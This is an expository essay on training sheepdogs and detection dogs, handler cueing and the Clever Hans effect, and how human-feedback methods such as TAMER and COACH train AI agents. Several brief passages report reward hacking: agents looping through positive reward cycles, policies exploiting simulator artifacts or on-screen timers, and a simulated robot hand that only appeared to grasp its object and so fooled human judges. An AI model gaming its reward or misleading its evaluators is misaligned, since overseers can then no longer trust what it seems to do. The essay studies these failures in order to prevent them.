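The stop is easiest to teach at the point of balance, where the sheep are standing still and the dog has the least reason to move. The handler says "lie down" as the dog pauses there, then rewards it by sending it off again. On the command "walk up", the dog approaches the sheep straight from behind, and they move toward the handler.

A herding dog also gets feedback from the sheep. They move away when the dog comes within a certain distance, and the closer it gets, the faster they go. A dog that cuts in too close while flanking will scatter them before it gets behind them, but one that swings wide will find them still together. This feedback only helps if the dog would rather hold the group than chase it. Some dogs find a bolting sheep more rewarding than a quiet one, which is one reason to begin with calm sheep.

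The handler also guides the dog through position and pressure. When the handler steps toward its shoulder, the dog tends to swing wider, and the handler then steps back. Stepping back is negative reinforcement, like releasing pressure on a leash.

All this help makes it hard to know whether the dog has learned the words or is simply keeping opposite the handler. Driving tests this, because the dog has to move the sheep away while it and the handler are on the same side of the flock. A flanking command may now send the dog away from the point of balance, and a dog that has been following the handler's position will run around to the far side and bring the sheep back. To prevent this, the handler gradually stops moving with the dog and gives commands from a standstill. *Sex differences in the herding styles of working sheepdogs and their handlers* (Kydd and McGreevy, 2017) lists driving as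 a standard element of a sheepdog trial. It comes after the outrun, in which the dog circles out behind distant sheep; the lift, in which it first sets them moving; and the fetch, in which it brings them to the handler.

A voice is hard to hear at several hundred meters, so handlers switch to whistles. The trainers in Farmers Weekly's *Sheepdog School* give the familiar voice command and add the whistle as soon as the dog responds. They start with "stop" and "walk on", and say that most dogs learn whistles quickly, sometimes in a handful of sessions. Research on conditioning suggests that giving the whistle before the voice command would work better, because animals learn little about a signal that adds nothing to one they already know. Later, the trainers vary the whistles to ask for a short flank or a full one, or for a stand instead of a lie-down.

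### Are the whistles arbitrary?

In the 1980s the animal behaviorist Patricia McConnell recorded more than 110 handlers of working dogs and horses, who spoke languages including Basque and Quechua. Although any whistle could in principle mean any movement, the handlers used similar sounds for the same purposes. They used short notes in quick succession to speed an animal up, long notes that hardly changed in pitch to slow or soothe it, and a single abrupt note to halt it when it was moving fast.

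McConnell also compared signals from the same person. One rider gave four tongue clicks to get a horse walking from a standstill. When the horse was already frisky, she gave half as many, further apart. To get it to gallop, she made more kissing noises with shorter gaps between them.

In a 1985 study, McConnell and Baylis compared shepherds from widely separated regions. According to *Barking in family dogs* (Pongrácz, Molnár and Miklósi, 2009), they found that short, high whistles urged dogs on and long, falling ones stopped them. The "stop" in *Sheepdog School* is also a longer whistle, which doesn't quite match the abrupt note in McConnell's wider sample. *Perception of human acoustic communication in the domestic dog* (Hannfors, 2013) resolves the difference by reporting two kinds of inhibiting signal, a long, steady note that slows an animal and a short, steeply falling one that stops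 it at once.

These recordings show how people signal to animals but not whether the signals work. Mammals of many species call faster when they are excited, so handlers' fast signals for a burst of speed might just express excitement. Handlers also learn from one another. To test the effect on the animal, McConnell's 1990 experiment trained young dogs to respond to different sounds. Four short, rising notes were significantly better than other sounds at getting the dogs to move, as they must when called. One long, falling note seemed better for keeping them still, but that result was not statistically significant. The two signals differed in length, repetition and pitch, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters.

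Later evidence is mostly indirect. Gibson and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which dogs were more likely to follow a pointing finger when the person spoke in a high, friendly voice. When the voice was low, they often sat down instead. In *The Power of Discourse*, a study of dogs and hand-raised wolves, dogs gave more correct responses in training sessions where the trainer's voice was higher, but wolves gave fewer. This was a correlation, and trainers may speak in a higher, happier voice because a session is going well. Snowdon (2021), in *Animal Signals, Music and Emotional Well-Being*, notes that parents in several cultures use much the same patterns with babies, short and rising to rouse them, long and falling to calm them. The results in his review of music played to dogs are mixed. Three studies found that classical music increased rest and three found that rock increased activity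 and barking, but two found no effect.

Quick, repeated notes probably help to get a dog moving, but it is less certain that long notes slow it down. Training can override this bias, since dogs also learn words whose sound has nothing to do with the action. A network that starts from random numbers has no such bias. A robot could learn to stop at four quick beeps as easily as at one long beep, unless its earlier training had already linked the beeps to movement.

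### Teaching a program by live feedback

Najar and Chetouani divide the signals that a teacher gives during a task into guidance, which concerns the next action, and feedback, which concerns the last one. A whistle is guidance, while a click is evaluative feedback because the trainer uses it to rate what the animal just did. Corrective feedback also shows what the learner should have done instead.

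Evaluative feedback requires only a button, so it appealed to researchers who wanted people without programming skills to train robots. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone proposed a method they named TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which the program treats each press as the trainer's opinion and learns to predict it. The more obvious approach is to treat each press as a reward and have the program maximize the total.

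A TAMER program estimates what feedback the trainer would give for each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It does not add up future rewards, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the action's consequences. Because people take time to react, the program matches each button press to the recent actions that probably prompted it, then moves its estimates for those actions toward the value of the press.

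*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) applied this to the Atari game *Bowling*, using a neural network that saw only the screen. Nine people each trained a program for 15 minutes. The network had already learned to compress the game's images, so the trainers' time went entirely into teaching it to estimate their feedback. They gave feedback about once every 25 time steps, and the programs also relearned from stored feedback every 10 steps. After seven minutes the programs scored higher on average than their trainers, and by the end six of the nine beat the person who had trained them. Standard reinforcement learning methods of the time scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

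The trainers tended to wait until the pins fell before they judged a throw, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the action that mattered. A version of the program that spread credit evenly over roughly the last four seconds did better than one that favored more recent actions. Clickers address the same problem of late rewards, but here the program accounts for the delay, so the trainer doesn't need good timing. *Bowling* suits the method because it involves few important decisions and anyone can see whether a throw was good. Judging a result can be much easier than producing it, which is also why a person who cannot smell TNT can train a dog to find it.

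### Feedback depends on the learner

TAMER assumes a trainer has a fixed opinion of each action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

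The researchers told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour. The table shows the feedback for the first step of that round.

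| Earlier behavior | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it was not. Feedback from the "bad" group differed significantly from that of every other group, but the other groups did not differ significantly among themselves. Because the researchers had told participants how good the dog was, the experiment may overstate how closely people track a learner without such help. Still, it shows that different people can praise or scold the same action depending only on what the learner did before. Animal trainers deliberately change their response to the same action when they raise the criterion for a reward.

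MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it behaves as usual in state s. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore positive for any action that is better than usual. Suppose three actions in a state have values of 0, 5 and 10, regardless of what the learner usually does there.

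| Action | Value | Advantage when the learner nearly always picks the worst | Advantage when it nearly always picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Middle | 5 | +5 | −5 |
| Best | 10 | +10 | 0 |

A trainer praises the middle action at first and disapproves of it later, as in the experiment. The trainer also gives larger rewards for larger improvements, and gradually stops praising the best action once the learner has mastered it.

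### How COACH uses the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this idea. An ordinary actor-critic program adjusts its policy using an error that estimates the advantage. COACH uses the trainer's feedback instead of calculating this error.

The robot acts according to its policy, and the trainer responds with +1, +4 or −1, or does nothing. The program matches the response to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions. Positive feedback makes the actions in the trace more likely and negative feedback makes them less likely, with the largest changes for the most recent actions.

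The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the researchers kept two traces of its past actions. In the trace used for feedback of +1 or −1, an action's weight shrinks by 5% at each step, so an action from a second ago counts about a fifth as much as the latest one. In the trace used for +4, the weight shrinks by 0.01% at each step, so an action from a minute ago keeps more than 80% of its weight. A trainer can therefore use +1 to reward a single movement and +4 to reward a whole performance.

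If the feedback equals the advantage, these updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve. People's feedback only roughly matches the advantage, so the researchers also tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. One of them taught it five behaviors, each in less than two minutes. For one behavior, the trainer borrowed a method from dog training. He first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave it +4 as feedback. Afterward, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to follow. TAMER learned the three simplest behaviors but failed at the two that the trainer built from parts, including this one. The only trainer was an expert and a co-author, so the demonstration shows what COACH can do but not how well ordinary users would manage.

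It also showed how TAMER can unlearn. The trainer wanted the robot to stay whenever it saw the ball and to drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer used many quick rewards to teach it to stay, then trained it further to drive. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it one reward, it drove forward.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 8 for staying and 3 for driving. The program stays and receives a single press, worth 1, which is 7 less than predicted. If it closes three-quarters of that gap, its estimate for staying falls to 8 − 0.75 × 7 = 2.75, below its estimate for driving. COACH would treat the same press as approval and make staying more likely.

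Silence is harder to interpret. It changes nothing in COACH, so the trainer can stop giving feedback once the robot does well and the behavior will persist. But silence may carry information. *Animal training techniques teach robots new tricks* (2016), a release from Washington State University, contrasts a dog trainer who withholds a treat after a mistake, so that silence means "wrong," with a professor who marks only the wrong answers, so that silence means "right." The university's researchers and their collaborators wrote an algorithm that accounts for how a particular trainer uses silence.

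### Reward as communication

A program that tries to maximize its reward will misinterpret its teacher's feedback if the teacher means it as a comment on behavior. In 2015 Mark Ho, Michael Littman and colleagues tested what people intend by feedback, using a virtual animal-training task. Participants gave feedback either on isolated actions or to an animal that learned as it went. The researchers compared the results with two models, one in which the teacher expects the learner to maximize its total reward, and another in which the teacher expects it to treat each reward or punishment as a message about whether that action was right. The second model fitted better in both experiments. Ho and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2019 from three further sets of experiments.

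The difference matters because people who use feedback as commentary don't make their rewards and punishments cancel out. Suppose a teacher gives 2 points for each step toward a door and takes away 1 for each step back. This is clear as commentary, but a step back followed by a step forward earns a net point, so a learner that maximizes its score can pace back and forth forever and never go through the door. MacGlashan and colleagues call such loops *positive reward cycles*. The simulated bicycle in the previous section circled for the same reason, though its designers had written that reward in advance. To prevent this, the teacher would have to punish every retreat about as heavily as they rewarded the advance it undoes, which people have no reason to do if they think they are communicating.

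The participants were teaching animated animals, and professional dog trainers may behave differently. Food also reinforces a real dog's behavior regardless of what the trainer meant by it. Experienced trainers have to consider what the dog can gain by repeating a mistake, while a person pressing a button may assume that the learner will understand the feedback.

### Where live teaching stands

Since then, robot researchers have often combined human teaching with an automatic reward and relied more on corrections than on scores. In a system that Jianlan Luo and colleagues published in 2025, a person watches a robot practice and takes over the controls when it goes wrong, while a separate network detects from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. After one to two and a half hours of practice, the robots succeeded almost every time at tasks such as inserting memory into a computer's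 motherboard. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence used a similar mix of practice and human takeovers to improve a model that makes espresso and folds laundry, though that model also takes instructions in words.

Live scores remain useful in games and simulations. In 2024 Lingyu Zhang and colleagues had 50 people train programs on tasks such as hide-and-seek by giving continuous feedback, which the programs added to the ordinary task reward. Ten minutes of feedback raised success rates by up to 30% over the same algorithm without a trainer. A second network learned to imitate each person's feedback, so training could continue after the person left.

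The shift to corrections makes sense because a correction supplies a better action, while a low score only rules one out. A dog trainer can lead a dog by the leash or lure it with food, but cannot temporarily take direct control of its movements.

### What an animal brings to the lesson

Dogs can also use human gestures to work out what a trainer wants. In *Use of human-given cues by domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) and horses*, McKinley and Sambrook (2000) found that dogs could follow a pointing hand even when the person stood closer to the wrong object. Trained gundogs did better than pets, and gundog breeds did better than other breeds, so both experience and inheritance probably contribute.

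Dogs also respond to scolding that nobody has trained them to obey. Gibson and colleagues recorded people who had to keep a dog away from a bowl of food for 30 seconds by voice alone, then played recordings to 56 shelter dogs that had food in front of them. The dogs were wary of any strange sound near the food, but they were most likely to leave it alone when the scolding came from a real human voice rather than an artificial one. Only eight dogs heard each type of recording, so the finer comparisons are uncertain, and the dogs may have learned about scolding in their former homes.

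A TAMER or COACH program receives only a number and the time it arrived, though the teacher may be giving much more information. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) filmed 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, while they trained a program to play a version of *Super Mario*. The program learned only from key presses, which earlier studies had found were frequent at first and sparse later. The researchers then trained a network to predict from a trainer's face whether a key press was positive or negative. The network did better when trainers had been told that their expressions would count, because they then exaggerated them. In a simulation, a program could learn from the predicted feedback alone.

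Animals also give their teachers information. According to AAHA's *Shepherd/linguist sheds light on using language with border collies* (2017), shepherds rely on their dogs to signal when a command was a mistake. A dog that hesitates shows its trainer that the lesson is unclear. The Washington State researchers built this into their virtual dog, which moved slowly when it was unsure and sped up as it gained confidence, so that people knew when to give clearer guidance. An ordinary policy acts at the same speed whether its best action scores far above the alternatives or only slightly above them, unless a designer makes the difference visible.

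## Cues that handlers give without knowing it

An animal that watches people closely is easier to teach, but it can also learn from movements that nobody meant as signals. The classic case is Clever Hans, a stallion that Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans seemed able to add, read and tell the time, and he gave his answers by tapping a hoof. Von Osten charged no admission, and in 1904 a committee that included a circus manager and a zoo director found no trickery. Hans could also answer strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a secret signal.

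### How Pfungst found the cue

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse Clever Hans could see. In one test, Hans had to tap out the number on a card. He was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time when the questioner had not. He also nearly always failed when large blinders hid the questioner from him. According to *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection* in the IAABC Foundation Journal, Hans had to see the face of a person who knew the answer.

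These tests showed that Hans got the answer from the questioner, but not how he got it. Pfungst watched closely and noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to see the hoof, and that Hans then began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads rose very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He could start Hans tapping without asking anything and stop him at any number. But he could not reliably keep his own body still enough to avoid giving the cues.

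Pfungst then took the horse's place in a laboratory. People thought of a number, and he tapped until he saw the head movement. Of 25 people, 23 made the movement without knowing it. Von Osten had sincerely tried to teach the horse arithmetic, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots, but the horse could earn the same rewards by stopping when a head moved, which was much easier to learn.

### A church with no drugs in it

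*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested whether something similar happens in police work. The researchers recruited 18 teams certified to find drugs, explosives or both. The teams searched four rooms in a church, which the researchers chose because it was unlikely ever to have contained either (UC Davis, 2011). Handlers were told that each room might hold up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms red paper marked the location of one. In fact, the researchers had hidden no drugs or explosives.

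One room had nothing added, and another had only the red paper. A third had hidden sausage and tennis balls as decoys to interest the dogs, and the last had the red paper at the site of a decoy. Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes at a time and in varying order, for a total of 144 searches. Whenever a handler called an alert, an observer who did not know what the room contained recorded the location.

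The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false. Ensminger and Papet note in *Cueing and Probable Cause* (2011) that 85% of the searches produced at least one alert and that only one team apparently made no mistakes. The average number of alerts did not differ significantly among the rooms, but the locations of the alerts did. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else, and the paper drew more alerts than the sausage and tennis balls did. Searches with no alert were more common in the rooms without paper.

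The paper markers therefore had a clearer effect on where handlers called alerts than on how many they called. The total of 225 alerts is harder to interpret because every handler believed that every room might contain a target. Without a comparison group of handlers who believed the rooms were empty, the study cannot show how many false alerts were added by believing a target might be present.

### The dog's mistake or the handler's

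A handler might call an alert at the red paper for several reasons. The handler may have cued the dog, for example by slowing down near the paper until the dog sat. The dog may have sniffed there a little longer than elsewhere, and the handler may have misread this as an alert. Or the handler may have been so sure the paper marked a target that they called an alert regardless of what the dog did. Only the first case involves a false alert in the strict sense, which is a trained response where there is no target.

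Lit and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they recorded the handlers' calls and did not film the dogs. UC Davis quotes Lit as saying that researchers should repeat the study with video to look for hidden cues.

Other evidence shows that handlers both cue their dogs and misread them. Ensminger and Papet describe an experiment in which dogs smelled fragments of a car bomb and then had to trail the person who had handled it. Two dogs picked the wrong person, and after watching the video the researchers concluded that the handlers had cued them. Misreading came up in a Nebraska court case, where a trooper said his dog had alerted by sniffing more intensely around parts of a car. He admitted that perhaps only someone familiar with the dog would have recognized this. The dog was trained to scratch at the source of a drug odor but had not scratched, and the court threw out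 the evidence.

Calling an alert regardless of what the dog does is the hardest to prove, because the handler may sincerely believe the dog alerted. Andy Falco, a former police dog handler who now testifies for defense lawyers, told NPR that he thinks cueing starts out subconscious but can become a convenience. The remedy depends on the cause. A trainer can teach a dog to ignore its handler, but a handler who misreads the dog has to learn to wait for the full trained response. Neither would stop a handler who wants an excuse to search.

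### What handlers objected to

Many handlers denounced the study. NPR reports that they felt the researchers had tricked them, and that Lit could not get their cooperation for further research. Ensminger and Papet make a more specific objection. They argue that the rooms may have held leftover odor, and that the researchers should also have used rooms where no target had ever been. To make the story convincing, an experimenter had carried bags of marijuana and gunpowder into each room at the start of every test day and briefly set them down by the door. This is a fair reason to doubt that all 225 alerts were responses to nothing. But no dog alerted at the doors where the bags had stood, and a trace of gunpowder does not explain why alerts clustered at pieces of paper.

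Ensminger and Papet also point out that few handlers in the field know exactly where the drugs are supposed to be. The test was more like a case in which police have watched a suspect drive off with a pound of marijuana than a traffic stop based on a vague suspicion. But officers can have strong expectations at traffic stops too. Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Walla Walla, told NPR that the dogs alert about 99% of the time because officers "already know what's in the car." If a dog alerts at nearly every car, its alert gives the officer almost no new evidence, even when the officer's suspicion is correct.

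### When handlers know only the number of targets

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, filmed 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams searching three areas. The first two areas each contained one target, and the last contained none. The researchers told half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty. They told the other half only that there were three areas to search.

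In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave false alerts, and knowing the number of targets did not significantly change these rates. Sport teams that did not know the number spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area than those that did, and their dogs looked back at the handlers about three times as often. Eight sport handlers knew the number and had already found both targets, but two of them still called an alert in the empty area.

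This is weaker evidence against Lit's result than it may seem. DeChant and colleagues told handlers how many targets there were but not where, so the handlers had no spot to steer a dog toward. The instructions may not have changed the handlers' beliefs, since both groups later reported about the same expectation of finding something in the last area. Many teams had also missed an earlier target, so a handler who knew the number would still have been looking for it. With about 20 sport teams in each group, a difference in false alerts of less than about 30 percentage points would probably not have been statistically significant.

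The video was more informative about misreading. When a team missed a target, the dog had typically sniffed it longer than a comparable spot nearby, by 3 seconds among sport dogs and 9.5 seconds among professional ones. The dogs had apparently noticed something without making it clear to the handler. Handlers might call those extra seconds an alert if they expect a target, or walk on if they don't. They cannot ignore such changes in behavior, because reading them is part of the job. One handler of explosives dogs interviewed in *Insights from the field* (Sucher, Medrano and colleagues, 2026) had learned that "you trained for the alert, but then you read the change."

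Together, the two studies make it likely that handlers' beliefs about a particular place affect where they report alerts. They do not show how often the dog, rather than the handler, makes the mistake.

### A handler who steered toward a snake

Researchers who know about unintentional cues can still give them. In *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula*, Schemel, Buchholz and Mausbach (2026) worked with a springer spaniel trained to find European adders hibernating underground. In field tests, the dog found 69 of 70 buried samples of shed skin and droppings without a false alert. They also tried the dog at two sites where tracking had shown the location of a live adder. The person who knew the tracking data stayed out of sight.

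The dog alerted within 50 cm of the right place at both sites. Schemel and colleagues report that the handler had unintentionally directed the dog toward the spot at one of them, probably because of what the handler knew from earlier surveys, so they count only the other find as independent. Keeping the informed person out of sight was not enough to prevent this, because the handler already had an idea of where the snakes would be.

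### Single-blind and double-blind searches

In a single-blind search, the handler does not know where the target is, but someone else present does. In a double-blind search, nobody present knows whether there is a target or where it might be.

| Type of search | Who knows the answer | What can still mislead the team |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The handler | The handler's own movements and expectations |
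| Single-blind | A judge or observer | The judge's reactions, which both dog and handler can see |
| Double-blind | Nobody present | Guesses about the number of targets, patterns in their placement, and other smells that come with them |

DeChant and colleagues compared the two kinds of blind search in a second experiment and found no significant difference in accuracy. But even in the double-blind condition, the judge knew where the target was. She stayed in the room, facing a wall, and told handlers immediately whether an alert was correct. She was also a researcher who understood unintentional cues. The result shows that a careful judge can watch a search without giving away the answer, but a judge who badly wants a team to pass might not.

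Even in a strict double-blind search, the handler can still guess where the target is. Schemel and colleagues also tested their dog on rows of five pipes, and they acknowledge that the handler knew one pipe always held a sample. The chance that the first pipe holds it is 1 in 5. Each time the dog correctly passes a pipe, the chance at the next one rises, first to 1 in 4, then 1 in 3, then 1 in 2, until the last pipe is certain to hold the sample. Dogs can learn this pattern too. Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, report that dogs tend to give false alerts at the last position in a row. Remedies include arranging the samples in a circle and varying the number of targets, sometimes using none.

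Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, rolls dice to decide where to hide drugs for certification tests. Sometimes this means that several searches in a row have no drugs to find. He told NPR that some new teams had failed such a run because the handlers did not trust their dogs. He thinks the handlers kept circling the car until they saw something that was not there.

Some cues don't depend on what people know. *Working Dogs*, a journal editorial, describes medical detection dogs whose performance suddenly dropped. Their trainers found that a urine dipstick had touched only some of the samples, and that the dogs had been using the difference. Blinding would not have prevented this. The only protection is to treat targets and non-targets identically. When Schemel and colleagues buried adder samples, their assistant also dug where there was no sample, and walked back and forth across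 the whole area so that the dog could not follow a trail to the right place.

Double-blind training makes rewards harder to give, because nobody present knows when the dog has earned one. After each alert in the pipe tests, the handler radioed the person who had placed the samples. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has developed an electronic alternative that pairs hidden radio tags with a detector, according to Army Technology.

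### Teaching a dog to ignore its handler

Dogs pay attention to a handler's movements because doing so has earned them rewards before. NPSA, the British government's protective security authority, describes how the habit begins. As a dog nears a training sample, it notices its handler getting a ball ready. It tries freezing, which is its alert, and the handler throws the ball. After some repetition, the dog freezes as soon as it sees or hears the handler prepare the ball, whatever it can smell. Papet, who trained and tested teams for homeland security work, lists many other cues from handlers, including changing pace, staring at a hiding place, tapping surfaces repeatedly, tightening the leash, and standing still for a long time near a target.

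The usual remedy is discrimination training, in which the trainer makes these movements useless as a guide. Suppose a handler slows down near nine out of ten targets but only one out of ten empty places. A dog could do well just by watching the handler's feet. If the handler deliberately slows down, stares and reaches for the ball as often at empty places as at targets, and the dog gets the ball only for real finds, these movements no longer predict a target. The dog's habit of sitting when the handler stops then fades (extinction). The handler also practices walking past a target so that the dog learns to stay with the odor while the person moves away.

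There is little direct evidence on how well double-blind training and empty searches work. DeChant and colleagues asked handlers how often they used each, and neither answer predicted their false alerts. But the sample was small, and handlers may have misremembered or exaggerated how often they trained this way. A dog cannot ignore its handler completely, because the handler directs the search. A handler who points to a car door may be asking the dog to sniff there or suggesting that it should alert, and the two can look the same to an observer. Lawyers have argued over this distinction in American courts.

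### What a policy can pick up

A policy trained in a simulator has no handler to watch, but it can still learn to respond to a signal that nobody meant to give, because reward training strengthens responses to anything in the policy's input that correlates with reward.

Some of these signals are artifacts of the simulator. The old Atari games that researchers use for testing unfold exactly the same way if the player presses the same buttons at the same moments. In 2018 Marlos Machado and colleagues discussed a program called the Brute, which exploits this by ignoring the screen and searching for a sequence of button presses that scores well. When the researchers made the games randomly repeat the previous button press a quarter of the time, the memorized sequences stopped working and the Brute's scores fell sharply.

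Other cues merely accompany success. In 2019 Xingyou Song and colleagues found that policies playing the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* responded to the on-screen timer. On a level the policy has practiced many times, the timer predicts what comes next, so the policy can use it to time its jumps. This fails on new levels, and blacking out the timer during training improved performance on them. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a related problem the same year in programs that learn by imitating an expert instead of from rewards. A program that can see a car's brake light may learn to brake whenever the light is on, although the light comes on because the driver is braking.

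Human trainers can influence a policy in two ways. If a robot's camera captures the trainer, a hand moving toward the reward button may become a cue, as the handler's ball did for the dog. This is the true equivalent of Clever Hans, and the designer can prevent it by keeping the trainer out of view. The trainer's habits can also affect the rewards. The people who judged the simulated robot hand described earlier, which only appeared to grasp its object, were never visible to it, so hiding them would not have helped, and the designer would have had to give them a better view.

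### Removing the feature

In October 2025 Xueyang Zhou and colleagues altered a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Leading policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks, where the objects stood almost exactly where they had during training. When the researchers changed conditions such as the objects and their starting positions, success rates fell as low as 0%. The policies still made grasping movements when the target object had been replaced with an irrelevant one. Replacing their written instructions with gibberish did not change what they did either. They had apparently learned to respond to the familiar scene.

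A robot policy usually receives camera images along with measurements of its arm's position. If the table is always the same height during training, the policy can learn to close the gripper at a certain arm position without using the images. To prevent this, Juntu Zhao and colleagues trained policies on camera images alone, using cameras with a wide enough view for the whole task. In tests on real robots at new heights, these policies succeeded 85% of the time on average, while policies that also received the arm's position never succeeded. When the researchers moved the objects sideways instead, the success rates were 64% and 6%.

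An engineer can delete one input to a fixed policy, leave the others unchanged, and run the policy thousands of times from the same starting point. No one could run such a clean experiment on a horse or a dog. Pfungst's blinders hid the questioner's whole body as well as the head movement, and Hans strained to see around them. A dog trainer cannot remove the tension in a leash without also changing how the dog moves, and the dog may learn something from the test itself.

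Tests that edit a policy's input can still mislead. A policy may fail when part of the screen goes black because it has never seen a black patch, so showing the wrong time on the clock is a fairer test than deleting it. Moving an object requires a different arm movement, so some of the collapse that Zhou and colleagues measured may reflect a lack of training on that movement. Swapping the object gives better evidence, because a policy that was responding to the target should not have grasped its replacement.

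The engineer also has to suspect the right feature. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that was good at recognizing horses. They mapped which parts of each picture influenced its decision and found that it relied on a small source tag in the corner of many of the horse photographs. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labeled the picture a horse. They called such systems "Clever Hans" predictors.

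## Making trained behavior hold in new conditions

An accidental cue does no visible harm until the dog or robot has to work without it. Even a dog that has learned the right cue may not respond to it when conditions change, so trainers have to prepare the dog for the ways work will differ from training.

A working animal may have to perform in a new place, as when a dog trained in warehouses searches a ferry. The target may take a new form, such as TNT from another factory or a far larger amount of it. The situation may also call for a different action. A guide dog that has learned to steer around trash cans can walk under a low branch that would hit its handler. More practice with trash cans will not teach the dog to stop for branches, because the handler's height never mattered in that task.

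### How trainers prepare a dog

To prepare a detection dog for new places, the trainer repeats a familiar exercise in one location after another and makes it easier after each move. The trainer also changes who hides the samples, who handles the dog and what is going on nearby. To prepare the dog for new forms of the target, the trainer collects samples from several sources and varies their age, amount and container. The non-targets have to vary in the same way. If the target, TNT, comes in ten kinds of container and the non-target, coffee, always comes in a glass jar, the dog can earn every reward by avoiding glass jars.

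A situation that calls for a different action needs its own lesson. To prepare a dog for low branches, a trainer can hang a bar across the path at head height, stop the dog in front of it, and reward the dog for stopping there or finding a way around.

Psychologists describe generalization with a curve called the generalization gradient, which shows how often an animal responds as a stimulus becomes less like the one it trained with. A dog whose curve is too narrow misses real targets that differ slightly from its training samples, while one whose curve is too broad gives false alerts to things that only resemble the target. To test how far a dog generalizes, a trainer can use probes, which are a few trials with a new version of the target mixed into an ordinary session. The trainer doesn't reward the dog on these trials, because a reward would start to teach it the new version.

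Dogs can even learn to respond partly to a sample's position in a row. Lazarowski and colleagues note that dogs may favor the position that earned a reward most recently or most often. If the target appears equally often at every position, a cluster of false alerts at one position reveals this habit.

### A path with no explosives

Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel (2005), in *The role of context specificity in learning*, showed that dogs can learn precisely where targets never occur. Seven highly trained explosives dogs alternated between two very similar paths. Path A always had five hidden explosives and path B had none. Within a few sessions, the dogs searched less on path B but as hard as before on path A.

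The researchers then used only path B and hid one explosive there every fourth day. The dogs were significantly less likely to find it than in the first experiment. To test whether scarcity alone explained this, the researchers repeated the schedule on path C, which was new to the dogs but also very similar. The dogs searched harder there and were more likely to find the explosive. Their poorer performance on path B was therefore due to what they had learned about that path. In a final experiment, the dogs had 12 daily sessions on path B with an explosive every time, and still did not regain their normal motivation.

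These dogs' earlier training had made them search wherever they were, and they searched path C at once. What they had learned about path B did not carry over to path C. This should reassure handlers who worry that one dull assignment will ruin a dog for all others, but a dog may be least likely to find a bomb at the site it patrols every day. Many sensitive sites discourage or forbid explosives even for training, so handlers cannot easily hide some there to keep the dog interested (Waggoner, 2017).

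### Familiar substances that smell different

Dogs often fail to recognize a familiar substance in a mixture. *Canine Olfaction* reviews an experiment in which 87% of dogs that knew the smell of potassium chlorate missed at least one of four explosive mixtures containing it. In another experiment, some dogs trained on different forms of ammonium nitrate did no better than chance when the sample also contained powdered aluminum.

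*Canine Olfaction* reports that training on mixtures tends to lead to better detection, and this training may also carry over to single odors. In *Dogs can detect the individual odors in a mixture of explosives*, Gazit, Goldblatt and colleagues report that dogs trained on mixtures of three or five odors could detect the components separately. But *Training with Multiple Structurally Related Odorants Fails to Improve Generalization* found that practice with several chemically related odors did not make dogs better at generalizing in ammonium nitrate detection. This may be because chemicals with similar structures need not smell alike to a dog.

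Dogs trained to detect a small amount of explosive may also fail to respond to a much larger amount. In *Case Study*, Aviles-Rosa, McGuinness and Hall (2021) investigated why two certified dogs had failed to detect 13 kg of explosive. All the dogs they tested found their usual training sample in a similar setting, so the setting probably didn't cause the failure. Most also recognized 30 g of the confiscated explosive. But even after training with 30 g, most did not alert to the full 13 kg until they were explicitly trained with the large amount.

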